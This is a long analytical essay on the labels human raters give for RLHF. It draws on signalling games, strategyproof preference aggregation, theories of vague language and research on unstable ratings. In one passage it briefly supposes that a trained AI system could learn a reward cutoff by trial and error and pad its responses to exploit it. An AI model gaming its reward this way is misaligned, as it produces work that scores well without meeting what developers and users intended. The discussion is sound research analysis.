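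All these categories have sharp boundaries. Jäger and colleagues prove that whenever a rater chooses partly at random between labels, some language without that randomness does strictly better. Their result resembles the economist Barton Lipman's theorem that vague terms can't work better than precise ones between parties who want the same thing.

### A rater who wants a higher estimate

The rater may not share the developer's aim. For example, she may like warm notes more than the developer does and want the reward model to overrate them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's in this way. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono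 and Kandori, 2021) replaces the proof that such equilibria exist, which contained mistakes, but the theorem itself was correct.

Suppose all qualities from 0 to 1 are equally common and the rater wants every estimate to be 0.05 too high. If she could type an exact number and the developer believed it, she would type 0.65 for a note worth 0.60. A developer who knew this would subtract 0.05. The rater would then have to add 0.10, the developer would subtract 0.10, and the inflation would never settle. Labels that each cover an interval of qualities can keep a stable meaning, because moving up one label usually raises the estimate by more than she wants.

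Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the calculation for this case. Call the amount of overestimation she wants $b$, and let $t_1$ be the boundary between an interval that starts at $t_0$ and one that ends at $t_2$. The developer reads each label as the middle of its interval. A rater who sees a quality of exactly $t_1$ must have no preference between the two labels, so the estimate she wants, $t_1 + b$, must lie midway between the two readings:

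$$t_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_0 + t_1}{2} + \frac{t_1 + t_2}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_2 - t_1 = (t_1 - t_0) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ intervals and the lowest has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

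With $b = 0.05$, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three intervals. The lowest has length $(1 - 0.6)/3 = 0.133$, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The cut points are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the developer interprets the three labels as quality estimates of 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A rater who sees a quality of 0.45 wants the developer to estimate 0.50. She chooses the middle label because its estimate is 0.20 too low, while the top label's is 0.23 too high.

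The rater's categories are narrow at the bottom of the scale and wide at the top, as one would expect from someone known to overstate quality, because her unfavourable labels are more believable than her favourable ones.

These are the developer's mean squared errors in the best equilibrium for each menu:

| Labels on the menu | Rater with the same aim | Rater who wants 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
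| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0233 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.0159 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0159 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 0.0159 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.0159 |

Adding labels can't restore detail that the rater has a reason to withhold. Suppose the developer offers her seven labels and at first reads them as seven equal intervals. She shifts every boundary down by 0.05, so she uses the lowest label only for qualities up to 0.093, instead of 0.143. The developer notices and revises the readings, and she adjusts again. The lowest label then covers qualities up to 0.055, in the next round up to 0.024, and in the round after that she no longer uses it. Seven labels can keep distinct meanings only if $b$ is below 1/84, or about 1.2% of the scale. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, her choice conveys nothing, even between two labels.

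The exaggeration doesn't benefit her either, because in every equilibrium the developer corrects for it and the average estimate equals the average quality. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the sender saw the case. In the example, the rater would do better still if she could commit to reporting honestly. Her mean squared error, measured from the estimate she wants, would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025.

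*Truthful AI Advisors* and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) both cite several laboratory experiments in which human senders revealed more than the theory predicts. The second also cites evidence that receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. The prediction of three intervals at $b = 0.05$ is therefore better read as what a fully strategic rater would reveal than as a forecast for actual raters.

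Language models, which now supply many training labels, depart even further from the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role, told them the true value and the bias, and logged 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true value plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in between 20% and 99% of their messages, so at least some of them could work out the strategic answer but didn't use it unprompted.

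The experiment concerned numbers in open text, and none of the models was judging responses. Still, a constant exaggeration like the models' would do little harm in RLHF, because adding 0.05 to every response's score leaves the reward differences unchanged. If a judge adds 0.05 only to warm responses, the difference shifts whenever a warm response is compared with one that isn't.

### Raters who steer the trained system

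In Crawford and Sobel's game, one sender tries to influence one estimate. A rater with strong opinions is more likely to care about how the finished AI system behaves, which other raters also influence. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this situation mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of $k$ raters gives her own weights to the features of a response, such as warmth or brevity. She labels a fixed set of pairs by forced choice and may label them as if her weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by labelling dishonestly, whatever the other raters do.

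Raters can exaggerate even in a forced choice, which offers no strong label to misuse, by choosing more consistently. If a rater's honest preference would lead her to pick the warmer note 62% of the time, she can pick it every time instead, and the reward model will learn a far larger difference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they show that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad, however many raters there are. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others claims to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. The method gives up what the others want in order to satisfy her.

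With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 20% for five raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter, which fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, or choose between two fixed options, which fails when both are bad.

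These bounds describe the worst cases, and most raters surely agree more than that. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a much better result by adding an assumption about which combinations of features the system can achieve. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses the system that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. If five raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.52 and the median is 0.5. If the last rater pretends that her weight is 5, the mean rises to 1.34 and the median stays at 0.5. A rater can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as she labels more pairs.

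This approach is difficult because it needs a separate estimate for each rater. HelpSteer3 has few labels per rater even for fitting thresholds, and a reward model built on a language model has thousands of features. With so little data, the guarantee would be very weak. Estimating weights for groups of raters would require less data per rater, but a median over groups protects only against a dishonest group, and a single rater could still distort the estimate for their own group.

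*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer already has each person's reported weights and asks how to combine them. One of its strategyproof methods reduces each person's report to a vote for one of the two options in every decision the system will face, and then counts the votes. Somebody who claims to care ten times as much still has one vote, so exaggerating strength achieves nothing. But the method also ignores sincere differences in strength, so three people who barely prefer A outvote two who would hate it.

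This argument for coarse labels isn't available on the threshold view, where discarding the strength of a preference only loses information. If raters have a stake in the result, discarding it also removes an opportunity to cheat. That benefit is larger the more raters disagree with the developer or one another.

HelpSteer2's merging rule already gives some of this protection, though Wang and colleagues presented it as a way to remove unreliable answers. Suppose two honest raters say that B is slightly better (−1 each), and a third wants A to win. If she answers +3, the developer drops the pair because the three answers span more than two points. If she answers +1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is still left out of training. So she can remove the pair but can't reverse the preference, and if a fourth and fifth rater also answer −1, the rule excludes her answer. With a plain average,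 her +3 would also have produced a rounded score of 0 against two honest raters, but against only one it would have made A win.

### Keeping the pass mark hidden

A sender may also prefer intervals when the listener would exploit an exact answer. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2026) models an auditor who can reject a company's accounts but can't write them. The auditor knows the proper value of an asset, while the manager knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9. The manager wants to report the highest value that the auditor will accept. The auditor's loss is the squared distance between the report and the proper value if she accepts, and 1 if she rejects, so she accepts any report within 1 of the proper value.

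If the auditor gives no guidance, the manager reports 8, she rejects it three times in four, and her average loss is 0.83. If she reveals the proper value exactly, the manager knows how far he can exceed it and adds 1 every time. She has to accept, and her loss is 1, the worst possible.

Her best strategy is to divide the range into five equal intervals, each 1.6 long, and reveal only which one contains the proper value. When she announces "between 1 and 2.6", the manager reports 2, the highest value she is certain to accept. That is 1 too high if the proper value is 1, but 0.6 too low if it is 2.6. She accepts every report, and her average loss falls to 0.25. In the terms used here, these messages are coarse because the intervals have exact edges, though Matsuno calls them vague.

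Matsuno points out that the auditor's messages are coarse for the opposite reason to those in Crawford and Sobel's model. Their sender would like to convey more but can't make the receiver believe her. The auditor's messages are truthful by assumption, and she withholds detail because the manager would use it against her.

The paper is about auditing and similar oversight, but a trained AI system is in a position somewhat like the manager's, since training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the developer's rule were that a note of up to three lines counts as short, the system might learn to write three lines whenever extra length earned reward in other ways. Coarse labels probably wouldn't prevent this, because an AI system in training gets a score for every attempt and can find the cutoff by trial and error, while the manager has one attempt and has to guess. The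 reward model also gives each response a single number, so the system never receives the raters' coarse labels.

The analogy fits the raters themselves better. A company that supplies raters may check their work by comparing their answers. Suppose it announces that it will accept any answer within one step of a colleague's on a scale from −3 to +3. A rater believes that A is "much better" (+3) and expects her colleague to answer +1, +2 or +3 with equal probability. An honest +3 passes the check two times in three, while +2 always passes. If she wants to keep her job, she will answer +2, and the developer will receive labels that agree well with each other but understate strong preferences. If the supplier kept the tolerance secret, she would find it harder to work out which answer was safe, though a cautious rater might then move even further towards the middle.

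### Whether real raters play such a game

No published study seems to have fitted one of these games to the labels of people who rate AI outputs yet, and there are good reasons to doubt that the fit would be close.

The equilibrium requires each side to know, or gradually learn, what the other does. A rater typically works under contract, follows written instructions and has little way of finding out what happens to her labels. When Meta's raters chose between four strengths of preference for Llama 3, they can hardly have expected the engineers to discard the two weakest. Had they known, a rater who slightly preferred the warm thank-you note would have had a reason to click "better", since her preference would otherwise be discarded. The developer's best reading of a label is the average quality of the cases that received it, but the developer has no independent measure of quality from which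 to calculate that average.

Raters' motives are a further problem for this view. A contractor who judges hundreds of thank-you notes probably doesn't mind how a future chatbot writes them. She is more likely to care about finishing on time and passing the quality checks, and neither interest corresponds to a fixed $b$. Political questions may be an exception, since raters might want a chatbot to share their views. Arena voters may be another, because someone who wants a favourite company's model to do well can vote for any answer that sounds like that model.

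Labels are not entirely cheap talk, because an instructed rater who departs from her own reading of the guideline risks failing an audit and may dislike doing it. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who lose utility when they depart from a private standard, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Without this loss, the sender reveals only which interval contains the truth, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. With even a small loss, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver comes close to learning the exact truth.

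This result doesn't transfer easily to labeling, though it seems to favor guidelines and audits. It depends on senders being free to keep inflating their reports until the differences between true values are large compared with the differences between private standards. A rater with seven labels can't go above the highest one. Bertomeu also finds that when a sender keeps closely to her private standard, the errors in that standard reach the receiver. Two raters who follow the same guideline strictly but understand "slightly better" differently will each be consistent and will still disagree.

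The claim that labels are conventions is the part of this view most likely to be right. Raters can adjust their words to what they think the reader expects even when they have no stake in the outcome. Such conventions may partly explain why HelpSteer3's two suppliers produced different patterns.

An experiment could distinguish this view from the threshold view. A developer would give two groups of raters the same pairs and the same menu of labels, but tell only one group that training will ignore every "slightly better" label. If the thresholds are part of how raters perceive differences, both groups should use that label equally often. If raters choose labels for their effect on the reader, the informed group should use it less, and mostly on pairs where they don't care which response wins. Changing the mix of pairs would be a weaker test, because raters might judge a difference by contrast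 with the pairs they have just seen, without thinking about the reader.

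## The view that vague labels can be useful

In the communication games, each label covers an interval with exact edges, but "slightly better" and most other words people use to grade things have no exact edges. Supporters of the vagueness view think people may gain something from this vagueness, or that it may be a side effect of an efficient way to learn a language. In either case, a developer who replaced "slightly better" with an exact definition might lose something.

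### Borderline cases and the sorites

Someone who knows that Gloria is 179 cm tall knows that she isn't taller than 180 cm, but may still be unsure whether she is tall. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) attribute the difference to whether the phrase fixes a threshold. "Taller than 180 cm" does, but "tall" means only that her height is at least some $t$ that the language doesn't fix. Context narrows the range of $t$, since a tall child is shorter than a tall basketball player, but people can still be unsure whether Gloria is tall even when they know which group she belongs to. A bad tape measure can also leave them unsure whether she is over 180 cm, but a better one would remove that doubt.

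The label "better", used as a grade above "slightly better", has no fixed threshold, much like "tall". There is also no rule that sets how much warmth makes up for an extra line in a thank-you note, so a rater can be unsure which note is better even if she doesn't have to grade the difference. The same goes for "helpful". Égré and Spector admit that words that depend on several qualities are harder to model than "tall", though they expect the same approach to work.

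Open thresholds lead to the sorites paradox. Imagine a row of 101 thank-you notes, each very slightly colder than the one before. The first is so warm that every rater calls it "much better" than the final note. It seems obvious that if one note is much better than the final note, the very slightly colder note after it is too. But applying that principle 100 times implies that the final note is much better than itself.

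The principle must fail somewhere, but nobody can say where, and any cutoff looks arbitrary. Luce's just noticeable difference doesn't explain this, because a rater may see exactly what changed between notes 40 and 41 and still think the change is too small to affect the label.

The ordered logit model replaces the principle with a gradual version. Suppose the reward difference falls from 2.0 to 0 in equal steps along the row, and the threshold for "much better" is 1.5. The chance of that label falls from 62% to 18%, but no single step lowers it by more than half a percentage point. Some philosophers would object that the model gives every note an exact chance of getting the label, while raters may also be unsure where the borderline cases begin.

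### Why randomising between labels doesn't help

In *Why is Language Vague?*, first written in 1999, Lipman (2025) asks why people tolerate vague words. His entire abstract is "I don't know." He assumes that the sender and receiver want the same thing, which rules out deliberate evasion. He then tries defining a word as vague if the sender chooses randomly between it and another word for the same case. He proves that randomising never does better than the best sharp rule.

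In an example that Égré and Spector credit to Lipman, people are 180, 185 or 190 cm tall and the only words are "short" and "tall". Suppose the three heights are equally common and the listener tries to guess a person's height with the smallest mean squared error. A vague speaker calls people of 185 cm "short" half the time and "tall" half the time. The listener's best guesses are then 181.7 and 188.3, and the mean squared error is 5.6. A sharp speaker always calls people of 185 cm "short", so the best guesses become 182.5 and 190, and the error falls to 4.2.

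The proof follows the same two steps. First, a random strategy's result is an average of the results of the sharp rules it mixes, so at least one of those rules does no worse. In the example, 185 is equally far from both of the listener's guesses, so always saying "short" leaves the error at 5.6 if those guesses stay the same. Second, the listener can adjust to the sharp rule, which cannot make the result worse and here lowers the error to 4.2.

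The loss from randomising can be small, though. *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language* (Lipman, 1999) describes a listener who has to find Mr X among three people at an airport and has time to ask only one of them. The listener can see who is tallest and who is shortest, and the speaker can say only "tall" or "short". If all heights from 0 to 1 are equally common and the speaker says "tall" for heights above one half and "short" for those below, the listener finds Mr X 58.3% of the time. If the speaker instead randomises for heights between one third and two thirds, with the chance of saying "tall" rising linearly from 0 to 1, the success rate drops only to 57.4%. The drop is small because neither word works much better than the other for people of middling height.

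Lipman argues that even if people can't judge height exactly, the theorem still applies to the speaker's impressions of height, and the best language divides those sharply. On the threshold view, a rater has noisy impressions but divides them at fixed points, so her labels are precise by Lipman's definition, however much they vary from one viewing to the next.

The theorem covers only people with shared aims. Blume and Board (2008) find in *Intentional Vagueness* that a vague language can leave both sides better off when their interests conflict. But people also use vague words when they have nothing to hide. Lipman thinks these words are obviously useful and that the standard models leave out the reason.

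### Learners who generalise

O'Connor (2013), in *The Evolution of Vagueness*, accepts that vague signals are inefficient but looks for a benefit in how people learn them. In her simulations, the states that the signals describe are ordered, like temperatures. The sender and receiver both get the largest reward when the receiver's act fits the state exactly, and a smaller one the further off it is.

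The players start without a language. For each state, the sender has an urn containing one ball per signal and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball per act. After each round, both add balls for the choices they made, in proportion to what they earned.

O'Connor gives an example with ten states and two signals. The state is 5, the sender happens to send signal 1, and the receiver picks act 6, which is one place off and earns 4.61 out of a possible 5. The sender adds 4.61 balls for signal 1 to her urn for state 5. The next time she sees that state, she sends signal 1 with probability

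$$\frac{1 + 4.61}{2 + 4.61} = 0.85$$

This ordinary rule leaves the sender's other urns unchanged. Under O'Connor's generalising rule, she also adds 2.79 balls for signal 1 to the urns for states 4 and 6, 0.62 to those for states 3 and 7, and smaller amounts to those for more distant states. The chance of signal 1 rises to 0.79 in states 4 and 6 and to 0.62 in states 3 and 7. The receiver treats neighbouring acts in the same way.

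One success now teaches the players about several states, so they learn faster, but they can never learn a sharp boundary. Suppose signal 1 has come to cover states 1 to 5 and signal 2 the rest. Every success with signal 1 at state 5 also makes signal 1 more likely at state 6, and successes with signal 2 at state 6 have the same effect at state 5. Both signals therefore stay in use near the boundary however long the players play, and this overlap grows when they generalise more widely.

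In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, players who generalised widely earned 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, compared with 41% for players who didn't generalise. The advantage of generalising widely depended on how many rounds they played. With 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisation O'Connor tried did best after 100,000 rounds, but a much narrower one did best after ten million.

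In O'Connor's model, vagueness is a drawback of learning quickly and has no benefit of its own. She acknowledges that a cleverer learner might be both fast and precise, since she compared only two kinds of learning. She also expects the complaint that vagueness was built into the model. She answers that the rule that produces it is psychologically natural, and cites a 1960 review that already covered 127 studies of generalisation in people and other animals.

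A new rater is in a similar position. She sees a few worked examples of "slightly better" and "better", then has to label thousands of pairs that match none of them exactly. If she labels each pair like the examples it most resembles, she will learn the job quickly but have no sharp boundary between the two labels. More practice wouldn't sharpen the boundary unless she also learned to generalise less. This is all inferred from a simulation, and a rater's situation differs from that of O'Connor's simulated players. They learn from the payoff of every round, while she may get feedback on very few of her labels and already knows roughly what "slightly better" means in English.

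### Imitators who confuse similar cases

Franke and Correia (2016), in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, produce blurred boundaries without generalising. Each member of a large population follows a sharp rule and occasionally copies another member's choice, more often if that choice works well. But members sometimes mistake one state for a similar one, both when they watch others and when they act. To show that such confusion is common, Franke and Correia cite an experiment in which two people tried to identify 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line. In over 9,000 trials, one was right about 44% of the time and the other about 35%.

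Franke and Correia show two simulated populations, each with 90 states and two signals. In the first, nobody confused states. After 200 rounds the population still hadn't settled, and its signals covered scattered stretches of the scale. In the second, people confused only very similar states. That population settled after 99 rounds on two unbroken regions with a gradual transition between them. Its language earned 95% of the best possible payoff, compared with 99% for the first population's.

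Confusion slightly reduced accuracy within a population, but it also made separate populations more alike. Populations with moderate confusion tended to put the transition in the same place, and a speaker from one could communicate better with a listener from another. In a later paper, *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, Correia and Franke (2017) report that vague populations can come to dominate precise ones under certain conditions.

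The most useful lesson for developers is that pooled labels can make the boundary between two categories look blurred even when each rater's boundary is sharp. Suppose ten raters each have a sharp boundary between "slightly better" and "better", but in ten different places. As the difference between two responses grows, the group's labels will shift gradually from one to the other, just as they would if every rater had a blurred boundary. Developers can't tell these cases apart using a dataset in which each rater labels each pair only once. The imitation process seems unlikely to describe a contractor working alone, though it might describe a team whose members check one another's labels. Nobody seems to have tested it on raters.

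### What "around 40" tells a listener

The models of O'Connor and of Franke and Correia explain why vague words persist, but not why a speaker would choose one. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) argue that a speaker can have a reason to do so when she is unsure of the facts and wants the listener to end up with beliefs as close as possible to her own.

Égré and Spector give an example about how many people attended an event. The number is a multiple of 10 from 0 to 80, and the listener initially thinks all nine values are equally likely. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 80 and strongly suspects 40.

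If she says "between 10 and 70", the listener rules out 0 and 80 and spreads the probability evenly over the remaining seven values. If she says "around 40", the listener learns that the number is within some distance of 40 but not what that distance is. Suppose 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 all seem equally likely as the distance. A true value of 40 would fit all five, 30 or 50 would fit four, and so on down to 0 or 80, which would fit only the widest. The weights are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 25. Dividing by 25 gives the last row of this table, in per cent:

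| Number of people | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Listener after "between 10 and 70" | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Listener after "around 40" | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Égré and Spector measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k P_o(k)\,\ln\frac{P_o(k)}{P_m(k)}$$

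where $P_o$ is the speaker's belief and $P_m$ the listener's belief after the message. It is 0 when the two agree completely. It comes to 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40". The vague phrase wins because it gives 40 the highest probability, as the speaker does, although it wrongly leaves 0 and 80 open.

Égré and colleagues prove that "around 40" raises the probability of numbers near 40 relative to numbers further away, whatever probabilities the listener started with. An interval leaves the relative probabilities of the numbers inside it unchanged.

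The result depends on how the listener treats a precise statement. "Between 30 and 50" covers 96% of the speaker's probability, yet its divergence is infinite because the listener rules out numbers that the speaker thinks possible. Real listeners surely allow for some error. If the listener allowed a 4% chance that the interval was wrong and spread it over the other six numbers, the divergence would be only 0.24, far better than "around 40". The speaker could also say "between 30 and 50, with 96% confidence". Égré and Spector exclude such statements from the comparison as cumbersome, and concede that vague words would have no advantage if speakers could describe their probabilities in full without extra effort.

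The evidence for the theory is still thin. Égré and colleagues argue mainly from intuitions about example sentences. They note that experiments could test their prediction about relative probabilities, but they cite only preliminary results. In *Colour Me Uncertain*, Cheung and Emerson (2024) tested a related probabilistic account on human data about colour words and had to modify the pure theory before it performed well.

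For a rater, "better" would work much like "tall". The developer would learn that the difference exceeds some threshold, but not which one, and so would consider large differences more probable without ruling out small ones. A rater who thinks A is much better but isn't sure might prefer this vague label to one defined as "at least 2 points better", which could be false. The ordered logit model already treats labels this way, and its formula is the same whether the uncertainty is in the rater's impression or in the position of the threshold.

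This application is also untested, and there is reason to expect it to help less than vagueness does in conversation. In the attendance example, the listener's average is 40 after either phrase, so a developer who needed only a single number for the reward model would gain nothing from "around". The shape of a rater's uncertainty could still help the developer decide how much weight to give her label. But a rater can also report her confidence with one more click, which is much less cumbersome than stating it in speech, though the confidence she reports may not be accurate.

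### Two definitions of vagueness

Égré and Spector's example only seems to contradict Lipman's theorem, because Lipman defines vagueness differently. In the example, both sides have the same aim, and a vague phrase beats the precise alternatives. Égré and Spector count the phrase as vague because the meaning of "around" leaves a distance open. Under Lipman's definition the speaker's language is precise, because she never randomises. She says "around 40" whenever she has the beliefs in the example, so each phrase corresponds to a definite set of beliefs.

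Égré and Spector think Lipman's definition picks out something other than vagueness. Suppose someone calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half. That person is randomising, but a square is a clear case of both words, not a borderline case of either.

In a postscript, Lipman replies that he doubts whether words mean anything apart from how people use them to communicate. He also says that he offered randomising only as the best definition of vagueness available in standard game theory, not as the right one, and that its failure was his point. His remaining worry about "around 40" is how much effort the alternatives would take. If speakers could sort their beliefs into sharply defined groups and give each group a word, that language would do at least as well.

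The two definitions lead to different checks on a label. A developer could show a rater the same pair several times and see whether her label changes. If it never does, she isn't randomising, but "slightly better" may still have no agreed boundary. She may have formed a habit that another rater wouldn't share.

### Whether to define the labels more sharply

Lipman's theorem gives developers who share their raters' aims a reason to try sharper definitions. Developers can also introduce such definitions more easily than ordinary speakers can, by writing them into the guideline. One explanation of vagueness is that people learn words from clear cases and never learn the exact boundary. Lipman objects that with a word like "tall", they could look up the cutoff and use a tape measure.

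Guidelines can make parts of a quality judgment precise, even though quality itself has no direct measure. A guideline could state that a response which breaks an explicit length limit can be rated "slightly better" at most. In the example of the three-line thank-you note, two raters who disagreed about how much an extra line matters would then give the same label. Liu and colleagues' 75% definition of "slightly better" likewise replaces an open threshold with a number.

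How much a sharper definition helps depends on why the labels vary. Suppose raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 1.8, as in the ordered logit model, and their thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined spread is about 1.88, so giving everyone the same threshold would reduce it by only 4%, because the impressions would still vary as much as before. The gain would be much larger if whole groups of raters used different thresholds on different kinds of prompt, as may have happened with HelpSteer3.

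Sharp rules can also be wrong. Lipman compares vague words to contract terms such as "with all due speed", which people use because they can't foresee every situation. Suppose a user asks for a two-line answer about cleaning a drain, and one response adds a third line warning against mixing two products that together produce toxic gas. Under the length rule, a rater could call that response "slightly better" at most, even though the warning might be the most important thing in it. The developer could add an exception for safety, but other cases would need exceptions too, and raters would have to remember them all. A definition that suited coding answers would probably not suit poems. Lipman notes that people could set a different cutoff for each context, and that nobody has a good model of whether exact cutoffs are harder to remember than vague meanings.

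Vague words may also help people find things. Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* argues this for scales such as size and colour, where speakers are likely to attach slightly different meanings to the same word. A developer looking for pairs with a large difference might similarly start with those labelled "much better" and then check those labelled "better", because another rater could have labelled some of those "much better".

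The sensible compromise is probably to define precisely what raters can count or check, such as length limits and factual errors, and to explain the rest with clear examples of each label. The boundaries between labels would stay vague where nobody has a good reason to put them in a particular place.

Lipman's last suggestion is that people may "have a vague view of the world" rather than precise views that they express vaguely. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who observed that a person can't be sure he has written the ten-word telegram that suits him best, since someone may suggest a clear improvement he hadn't thought of. A rater comparing two thank-you notes may likewise have no exact degree of preference for a label to capture. She would still choose a label if the options were more precise, but she might be forming the preference as she chose.

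## The view that the rating task produces the preference

The constructed-preference view holds that a rater forms her preference only as she answers. If so, a developer can't recover her "true" preference with better thresholds or more labels. A different question might have led her to a different preference that was just as sincere.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect this problem to survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically, but many label menus lack one.

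In a milder case, which psychologists call a constructed preference, a person cares about the relevant considerations but has no ready-made verdict, so she builds one from whatever seems important at the time. In gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected. People also react differently to the same treatment depending on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

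The rater with the two thank-you notes may be in this position. She likes warmth and thinks people should get the two lines they asked for, but she has never had to decide how much warmth makes up for an extra line. She may choose the short note if the guideline opens with a paragraph about following instructions, and the warm one if it opens with tone.

The strongest argument for the view is that raters probably don't have a stored answer for every pair. They quickly judge texts they have never seen before, on mixtures of qualities they have rarely had to weigh against each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they doubt this for close calls and questions of value.

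### Scores that change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to fulfil various requests. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

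Both rates are poor estimates of instability. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. A person who gives different scores to different answers may like one answer better. The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the prompt they thought more harmful over 15 points higher, which the researchers count as consistent later in the same paper.

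Better evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts (such as careless reading) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges. But a rater might have scored a greeting against other models' greetings, or used 50 to mean "no opinion". The changing scores show that the rater used the scale inconsistently, but the researchers inferred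 the reason. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

PluriHarms allows a cleaner test of wording. Three of its seven pairs ask for essentially the same thing in different words:

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
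| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on the app and the reactor. For the app, their changes nearly cancelled out, so a developer who averaged many raters would get nearly the same answer from either wording. But the second wording lowered the reactor's average by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't remove that effect.

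The reactor result still doesn't prove that raters lacked a stable view of the danger. The second wording refers to maximising power output, which a rater with no technical knowledge might take for a question about efficiency. She could firmly oppose helping people sabotage reactors and not realise that this was such a request. Explaining the request to her would then help more than asking her again.

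### What filtering removes

The abstract of the paper says that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average scores by over 13 points. Both figures come from PluriHarms and use a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

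$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out one half would move the overall average by less than this gap, about 6.6 points if the halves are equal in size.

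To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the low-ratio half, and on 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If that figure combines both counts, filtering out inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 of the 28 changes.

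The filter also probably removes more than noise. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests at 80 each because she objects to all of them. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from looking up a public figure's degree to tracking down a private address. Suppose also that both would give the same scores a month later. The first rater's ratio is 0, while the second's could easily be close to 1, so the filter would keep the first and drop the second. The average harm score would rise from 65 to 80, even though the dropped rater's scores were stable.

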